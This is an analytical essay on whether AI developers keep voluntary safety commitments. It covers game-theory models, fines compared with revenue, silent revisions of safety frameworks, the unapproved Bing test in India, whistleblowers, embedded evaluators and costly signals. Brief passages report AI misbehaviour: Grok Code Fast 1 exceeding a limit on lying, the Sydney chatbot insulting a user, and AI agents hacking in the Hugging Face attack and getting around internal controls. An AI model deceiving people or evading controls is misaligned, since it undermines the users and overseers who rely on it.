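*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to study promises between pairs of developers. Unsafe developers move faster but risk losing everything. If they are 1.5 times as fast, safe development spreads by itself when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better with unsafe development. In between, they would do better if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads.

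Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it is penalized with slower progress. Developers that refuse to promise face no penalty. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to make the promise, keep it and punish partners that broke it, while developing unsafely against any that refused to promise. At low risk, developers that openly refused did best. Punishing all unsafe development would have slowed them, which is the "over-regulation" in the paper's title.

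The result depends on effective penalties. When punishing a partner slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers made the promise and ignored it. The White House and Seoul commitments had none of the penalties that made promises work in this model. The model also favors voluntary commitments in other ways. Developers can see when a partner breaks its promise, nobody disputes what the promise means, and the payoffs include no harm to the public.

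*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added users and regulators to the model. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) set out the payoffs and worked through the game with numbers. A developer earns 4 if users adopt its product, loses 0.5 by complying, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it breaking the rules. It therefore earns 3.5 if it complies. If it breaks the rules, it earns 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one, so complying is the better choice only if more than a third of regulators are strict. This is the one-shot inequality with L set to zero.

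Regulators also have a reason to be lenient, because strict enforcement costs them money and they benefit when users adopt AI whether or not they enforce the rules. Buscemi and colleagues report that the evolutionary version of the game usually ended with trusting users, developers that broke the rules and lenient regulators. Users can improve this outcome if they adopt AI only when regulators have a reputation for strictness, because lenient regulators then lose the benefit of adoption. When they had language models play the game, this conditional trust encouraged safe development among GPT-4o players but produced little trust among Mistral Large players. That difference is better evidence about the two language models than about companies.

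Users can also check developers directly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings in which checking reduces the user's payoff. Suppose there are 20 rounds, a developer earns 10 in each round the user stays, and safety costs it 2 per round. If the user checks and leaves after the first unsafe round, an unsafe developer averages 0.5 per round over the 20 rounds, while a safe one earns 8 per round. The developer then has good reason to be safe even without a fine.

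But once most developers are safe, users can save money by no longer checking, and an unsafe developer then earns 10 per round. Bashir and colleagues found that safe AI stays in wide use only when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. They assume that users who check can recognize unsafe AI, but few users could do this for a risk such as help with biological weapons.

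### Maximum penalties and current revenue

Real penalties, especially California's, are small compared with the largest developers' revenue. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes, and Anthropic, with revenue of $16.96 billion, did so about every 8 minutes. A court could find several violations, but in the one-shot example it would take 250 maximum fines to make compliance worthwhile if the developer faced no other loss.

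California had considered heavier penalties in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

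The European Commission's page *Article 101* gives the EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it infringed the rules intentionally or negligently, or failed to comply with certain requests.

Basing fines on the previous year's turnover favors fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. The maximum fine in 2027 would be at least about $1 billion, because the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. For OpenAI, Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* gives only an annualized figure for 2025, which projects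 a recent pace over a whole year. OpenAI's actual turnover was probably lower, so the table gives an upper estimate.

| Maximum fine in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (13 minutes of third-quarter revenue) | $1 million (8 minutes) |
| EU AI Act | Up to about $600 million (5.5 days) | About $138 million (18 hours) |

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter in the one-shot example. With p at 0.2, a fine of $600 million has an expected cost of $120 million, more than the $50 million cost of complying. A fine of $138 million would not be enough on its own, but it would lower the amount L must exceed from $249 million to $112 million. These figures assume that the Commission would impose the maximum.

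Regulators also need evidence that is hard for a developer to game. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator that sees only an AI service's outputs and wants to make breaking the rules unprofitable without driving out compliant providers. They proved that the regulator can do this only if any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant.

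Rules with several tests often fail that condition. Suppose a service must score above 60% on each of two tests. One AI model scores 90% and 50%, and another scores 50% and 90%, so neither passes. A provider that sends half its queries to each would average 70% on both tests and pass without improving either model.

### Whether other losses are large enough

If fines are small, deterrence depends on L. Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that L is large because a developer that breaks a commitment could lose customers, investors and staff, and face lawsuits. The evidence for each of these consequences is incomplete. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on such models, lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future work.

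Customers have not left in large numbers. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose another 47% in the third. But these totals are too coarse to rule out smaller losses. The $249 million loss in the example is only 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, and new products and price cuts could easily have offset it.

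Investors may exert stronger pressure. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reported growing concern that hacking by AI agents could affect Anthropic's stock market listing. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, citing safety concerns, said in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public. Even so, by November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion. At that valuation, a 0.02% fall would cost shareholders $250 million. But investors could also mark a company down for falling behind its rivals, which would add to the cost of complying.

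Losing key staff could also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 came to more than $6.6 million per employee, so $249 million is roughly the revenue of 38 average employees. This comparison is rough because a company does not lose its average revenue per employee whenever someone leaves. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% over the same year, so dropping the pause pledge did not stop it from hiring, but the headcount figure does not show whether safety researchers left or turned down offers.

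Liability is the least predictable part of L. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than a fine under SB 53. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

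California's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If courts accept that argument, breaking a public commitment will become more expensive. Developers could then keep their commitments, or they could reduce their legal exposure by making fewer of them or withdrawing them before they come due.

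## What outsiders can see: measured compliance, silent revisions and hidden breaches

A developer will lose customers or investors, or be sued, over a broken promise only if somebody outside the company finds out. Researchers have measured whether companies published evidence of keeping their promises and whether they told readers when they changed them. Neither kind of study can detect a breach that leaves no trace in public documents. To learn of those breaches, outsiders depend on employees, incident reports and evaluators with access to the company.

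### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them. For example, the companies' promise to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the files.

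A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The security of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the scores of the individual companies.)

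A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had protected its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept its security promise in full and still scored zero. It would have had a good reason not to publish details, since a full account of its defenses could help a thief. The commitment also fits some signatories poorly, because they develop few models of their own.

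Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could be harmful. But they argue that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore shows that a company published evidence of a relevant step, but doesn't show whether the step was enough.

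The scores are better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how well they complied. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have kept more of their promises, or they may have published more. More than a year after signing, most signatories had given the public no way to tell whether they had kept their promises on the security of model weights.

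The safety frameworks that followed are not much easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The comparison is harsh, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 54%.

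Some of the lowest scores were for the parts an outsider would need to prove a breach. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an outsider can hardly prove a breach when it doesn't pause.

### Measuring silent revisions

An outsider has to know whether a commitment has changed before checking whether the developer kept it. Developers usually publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify.

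*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

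| Classification | Change to the framework | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta may now deploy a high-risk model if its mitigations reduce the risk enough; before, it would not release one | The changelog records the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews became less frequent |
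| Silent | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling outside research and government access shrinks to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account leaves out. It has a strict and a lenient form, because a partial announcement can count either way. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number that the developer partially announced, then

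strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Microsoft's 2026 revision made 21 material changes. The company announced 3, partially announced 5 and did not announce 13. The share of silent changes is 86% (18 of 21) if partially announced changes count as silent, and 62% (13 of 21) if they do not.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 252 of these changes (64%) were silent, and on the lenient reading, 118 (30%) were. The difference comes from changes, about a third of the total, for which the developer named the general subject but did not say what had happened to the commitment.

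xAI made the other four revisions. It published no account of any of them, so they have no rate and do not count toward the 64%. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71%. One of those changes, in June 2026, replaced a numerical limit on lying, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded, with a general test of whether a risk is acceptable.

### Which changes developers leave out

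Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes that Zhu traced from an earlier version weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48%. Neither number shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both count a minor procedural change the same as a change to a promise to stop.

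Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the shares were 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to be clear about a weakening.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the factor of two and the dates, and compared progress only with "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

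Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may record only the changes they had in mind, but that alone would not explain why they describe weakenings less clearly. An organization that wants to look responsible has a reason to say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Staff who are proud of a new safeguard could also produce the same pattern without meaning to hide anything.

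Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and openly defended ending its unilateral pause pledge. Even so, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five other revisions, but not for this one, the largest. When Zhu traced one of those revisions in full, its redline showed all five material changes. On the strict reading, two of them would have been silent if Anthropic had published only the changelog and version history. But a redline shows a changed comma as prominently as a changed threshold, so readers have to judge which edits matter.

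The main doubt about these figures is over how the changes were coded. A Claude model helped classify them, and Zhu, who designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test, was the only human coder. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models classified a sample and agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

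Most of those disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. The lenient rate was also sensitive to an earlier judgment. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by framework section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%.

The statistical test used for the 70% and 52% figures treats every change as independent, but changes made in the same revision are not. Still, the pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, so its direction is more certain than its size.

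Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires the missing information. SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change, and the Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a developer can write that changelog in general terms. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

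### The India test

Even a clear commitment is of little use to outsiders if they cannot see what the company does. The longest-running dispute over a hidden breach concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had also agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment".

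Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval for the tests. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

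Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this to the newspaper, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified similarly in May 2026 in Elon Musk's case against Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand and Campbell's testimony is not a court finding, but Shaw's denial can be right only if several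 former insiders are wrong about the same event.

Part of the episode was public from the start. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts how the complaint became news only in February 2023, after the new Bing had alarmed users elsewhere. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic.

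Microsoft then explained that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested the chatbot there.

Readers of the forum post could see that a chatbot was insulting a customer, but they couldn't tell which model had written the insults or whether a safety board had approved the test. Those facts were in the two companies' records, and a former employee made the allegation public about eighteen months later.

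OpenAI's directors may have known little more than outsiders did. According to the summary of Hagey's book, Altman did not tell them about the unapproved test. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). These are one side's accounts of a bitter dispute. If they are accurate, a company's promise that its board will oversee safety decisions provides less assurance than it appears to, because directors can oversee only what executives tell them about.

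### Concealment and ignorance

A breach is concealed only if someone knows about it and withholds it. If Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft knew it was running the test and the safety board later found out, but neither told the public. That would be a failure to disclose, though it would not prove that anyone planned a cover-up. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors were uninformed.

Anthropic discovered the 2026 incidents in its model evaluations only months after they happened. Until then, it could not have reported them to a regulator, and a spokesperson who denied that any had occurred would have been honestly mistaken.

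Ignorance can also be partial. Before the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's teams saw a warning sign, but the company's leaders missed its significance.

Fines and lawsuits can discourage companies from hiding problems, but they do little about problems a company doesn't know it has. A company can find those only by keeping detailed records and having people or software examine them, and penalties may even discourage it from looking. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a company that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report than one that has just as many incidents but rarely looks.

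Because these reports are confidential, outsiders also cannot compare how many incidents each developer has had. Even if they could, they would need to know how closely each developer monitors its models, because few reported incidents can mean either good safeguards or poor monitoring.

### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

Outside groups can catch some silent revisions by saving copies of developers' policies. The Midas Project does this with its AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits, including unannounced ones. Such records are useful because developers sometimes replace a document without changing its name or version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made trivial corrections, but in one, Meta deleted words that had extended its framework to models that merely match the most advanced ones.

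Anthropic publishes a list of changes to the compliance framework it keeps for SB 53, but the site that hosts the framework no longer has the three earlier versions. Readers therefore can't check the list against the old text unless someone saved a copy.

An archive of policies would not have exposed the India test. To learn about conduct inside a company, watchdogs depend on people who were there. In 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) described as a lengthy collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Such a collection can reveal a pattern in scattered complaints, but watchdogs cannot compel anyone to supply the missing documents.

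Speaking out can be expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, believing that his refusal could cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it had never taken back vested shares and would not. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from them.

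Kokotajlo and his colleagues argued in an open letter that confidentiality agreements still prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised them pro bono, pointed out that traditional whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct. Skipping a review by a voluntary safety board might be reckless but legal, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

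SB 53 has narrowed that gap. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Because the law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, an employee can now report a broken framework commitment as a legal violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

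The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may fall outside it. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to act, but not to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators. A concern can therefore reach the state through a protected channel without becoming public.

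### Evaluators inside the companies

Whistleblowing reveals a problem only after an employee decides to take a personal risk. A developer can instead give outsiders regular access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026, that six METR staff members had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

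OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators may see a decision that executives would rather not publicize, and may notice something in the company's data that its own staff missed. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, for instance, relied on figures the company had not published.

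The agreed scope is the most serious restriction, because an evaluator whom a company invites to study one model may never learn about a test of another. The India test would have been especially easy to miss, since a business partner ran it. Companies also have legitimate secrets to redact, such as security flaws they have not yet fixed, but readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Delay can also make an accurate report useless for the decision it concerns, if the model is already on sale when the report appears.

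Comparing METR and the other evaluators to bank examiners is generous to the companies. Banks are legally required to accept inspections, but the evaluators have access only because the developers agreed to it. They therefore have a reason to avoid disputes that might end that access. Publishing a harsh report anyway would be good evidence of their independence.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them frankly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

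The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts can both be true, since employees can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. OpenAI has good reason to control such information, particularly after the summer's security failures, and it could not operate if every researcher decided alone what to share. But the company writes the rules about what its staff may tell the people who assess it. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the three disclosed something dangerous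 or something OpenAI would have preferred METR not to hear.

OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later is consistent with its claim that it does not object to outside scrutiny, but equally consistent with wanting that scrutiny to pass through channels it controls. Either way, researchers who do not know which conversations their colleagues lost their jobs over have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing rules on what staff may tell an embedded assessor without asking permission.

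## How developers can show that they still mean to comply

A developer that has dropped one safety commitment may still intend to keep the rest. Saying so proves little, because a developer with no such intention would say the same. Political scientists have studied this problem between rival states. Their solution is the costly signal, an act that others believe because its drawbacks would deter anyone who did not mean it.

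### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a national leader to send such a signal. A leader can tie hands by making a public threat or promise that voters at home would punish the leader for abandoning. A leader can also sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive immediately, whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

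Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signaling. Tying hands is a commitment because it changes what the sender will later find worthwhile, whereas sinking costs only reveals what the sender wanted all along. A published safety framework ties a developer's hands if customers, staff or courts would punish a breach. A testing laboratory is a sunk cost because, once it is built, the developer faces no extra penalty for ignoring its results.

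Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner then applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
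| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later and repeatedly, even if it keeps its word | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek's experiments found that each mechanism could improve credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

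*Decoding Intentions* includes a case study of language model releases. Anthropic initially held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a comparable product, and the report treats this decision as a credible signal because the company gave up future revenue. The report judges that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had less effect because the rush that followed ChatGPT drew attention away from it. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared.

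### When a signal separates the sincere from the insincere

Suppose a developer can sign an agreement that lets inspectors in and makes it pay $300 million if they find a breach. In this invented example, signing costs $10 million and builds trust that brings in new contracts worth $80 million. Inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of developers that comply, which adds an expected cost of $6 million. A sincere developer would adopt the safeguards anyway, so it gains $64 million on average by signing.

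An insincere developer would rather not spend $100 million on the safeguards. If it signs but skips them, it expects to pay $120 million in penalties and lose $50 million overall, assuming inspectors catch 40% of breaches. If it signs and complies, it loses $36 million. It does best by not signing, so a signature shows that a developer is sincere. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Insincere developer signs and breaches | Insincere developer signs and complies | Result |
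|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | −$50 million | −$36 million | Only the sincere developer signs |
| Inspectors catch 20% of breaches | +$10 million | −$36 million | Both sign, and one cheats |
| Safeguards cost $50 million | −$50 million | +$14 million | Both sign and both comply |

Signing without intending to comply is profitable whenever inspectors catch fewer than about 23% of breaches. If developers did this, customers would eventually learn that signatures meant little, and the $80 million would shrink. When safeguards are cheaper, customers can no longer tell from a signature who was sincere, but signing makes even the insincere developer comply, which is at least as good for the public as knowing who is sincere.

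Sunk costs are harder to use. If a launch delay costs a sincere developer and an insincere one $60 million each, and each gains $80 million in trust, both will delay. The delay distinguishes them only if trust is worth less to the insincere developer, perhaps because it expects to lose that trust sooner, when customers find out it is insincere. If trust is worth $50 million to that developer, it won't pay $60 million for a delay, but the sincere one still will.

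Real signals rarely come with such figures, but outsiders can ask what the developer gave up, who could check the act and whether the developer could reverse it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds "fakeability", or how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

### Marked-up policies and restricted models

A marked-up copy of a revised policy takes almost no work to produce. It shows critics every weakened promise, so publishing one is most damaging for a developer with something to hide. Anyone who has the old version can check the markup, and the developer cannot take it back once readers have saved a copy.

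The developer can, however, choose not to publish a marked-up copy of a revised policy, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise to publish one with every revision would be a stronger signal, because people could then see that the developer had broken its promise if a copy was missing.

Dated corrections work in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 begins with a changelog, in which the company acknowledges that the original version gave incorrect results for one coding test. Anthropic corrected them on September 2, four weeks after publishing the right numbers in another model's system card.

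Restricting a model to vetted users can require a developer to give up much more. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorized group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so even a developer that sincerely restricts a model may fail to keep unauthorized users out.

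The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that Anthropic faced frequent outages and a shortage of computing power that spring. A company that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by withholding a model from new customers.

The same article reports that some users balked at the guardrails on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Among about 120,000 companies using Anthropic or OpenAI tools, Anthropic's share of spending on the two developers fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Cheaper models from OpenAI also contributed, so the guardrails do not account for the whole fall.

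Customers knew they had no access to Mythos, but they could not easily check whether the danger justified the restriction. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for the models that followed. Anthropic could widen access at any time but could not recover the months it had given up.

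### Delays

Outsiders can verify a delayed launch more easily than delayed training. When OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, customers could see that the model was not on sale, but they could not tell when it would otherwise have been ready.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, but the delay left nothing comparable to observe. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

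*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up part of the time lost to the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers may be a better signal that it still means to comply than the delay itself, because they slow its progress for as long as they last.

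The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's October 26 stock market filing, in which the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the company, concluded from it that Anthropic had moved something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei publicized the delay. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, since investors had known about it for a month and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

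Anthropic, which alone decides when to resume, has said it will wait longer if its security is not good enough by January. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay named nobody to check that the company waits the full 14 days.

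Developers could use embedded evaluators to show that they still mean to comply, but the evaluators can tell the public only a limited amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

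### Asking for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. Citing Politico, Constantin reports that the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement did not cover the attack.

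OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal and placed OpenAI's opposition in 2024, the year SB 1047 was vetoed. Lawmakers did not introduce SB 53 until 2025.

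The request caused OpenAI some embarrassment but cost it little money. The new duties might also have burdened OpenAI less than its rivals, because it had already announced that it would monitor Astra during training. The proposed definition of a serious incident was also narrow. It covered conduct that could both bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that reached the internet but threatened nobody's data might not count.

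Anyone could read the request, but only legislators and their staff could tell whether OpenAI's lobbyists were asking for the same thing in private. Anthropic's experience shows why this matters. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but in October 2026 a draft federal bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked, and critics said the bill would override parts of the California law. According to Tech Trenches, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the language. In November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

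OpenAI could drop its request for the amendments at any time before California acted, but it could not release itself from them once they passed. Asking for regulation is therefore a strong signal that a company still means to comply only when it spends money and political influence on getting that regulation.

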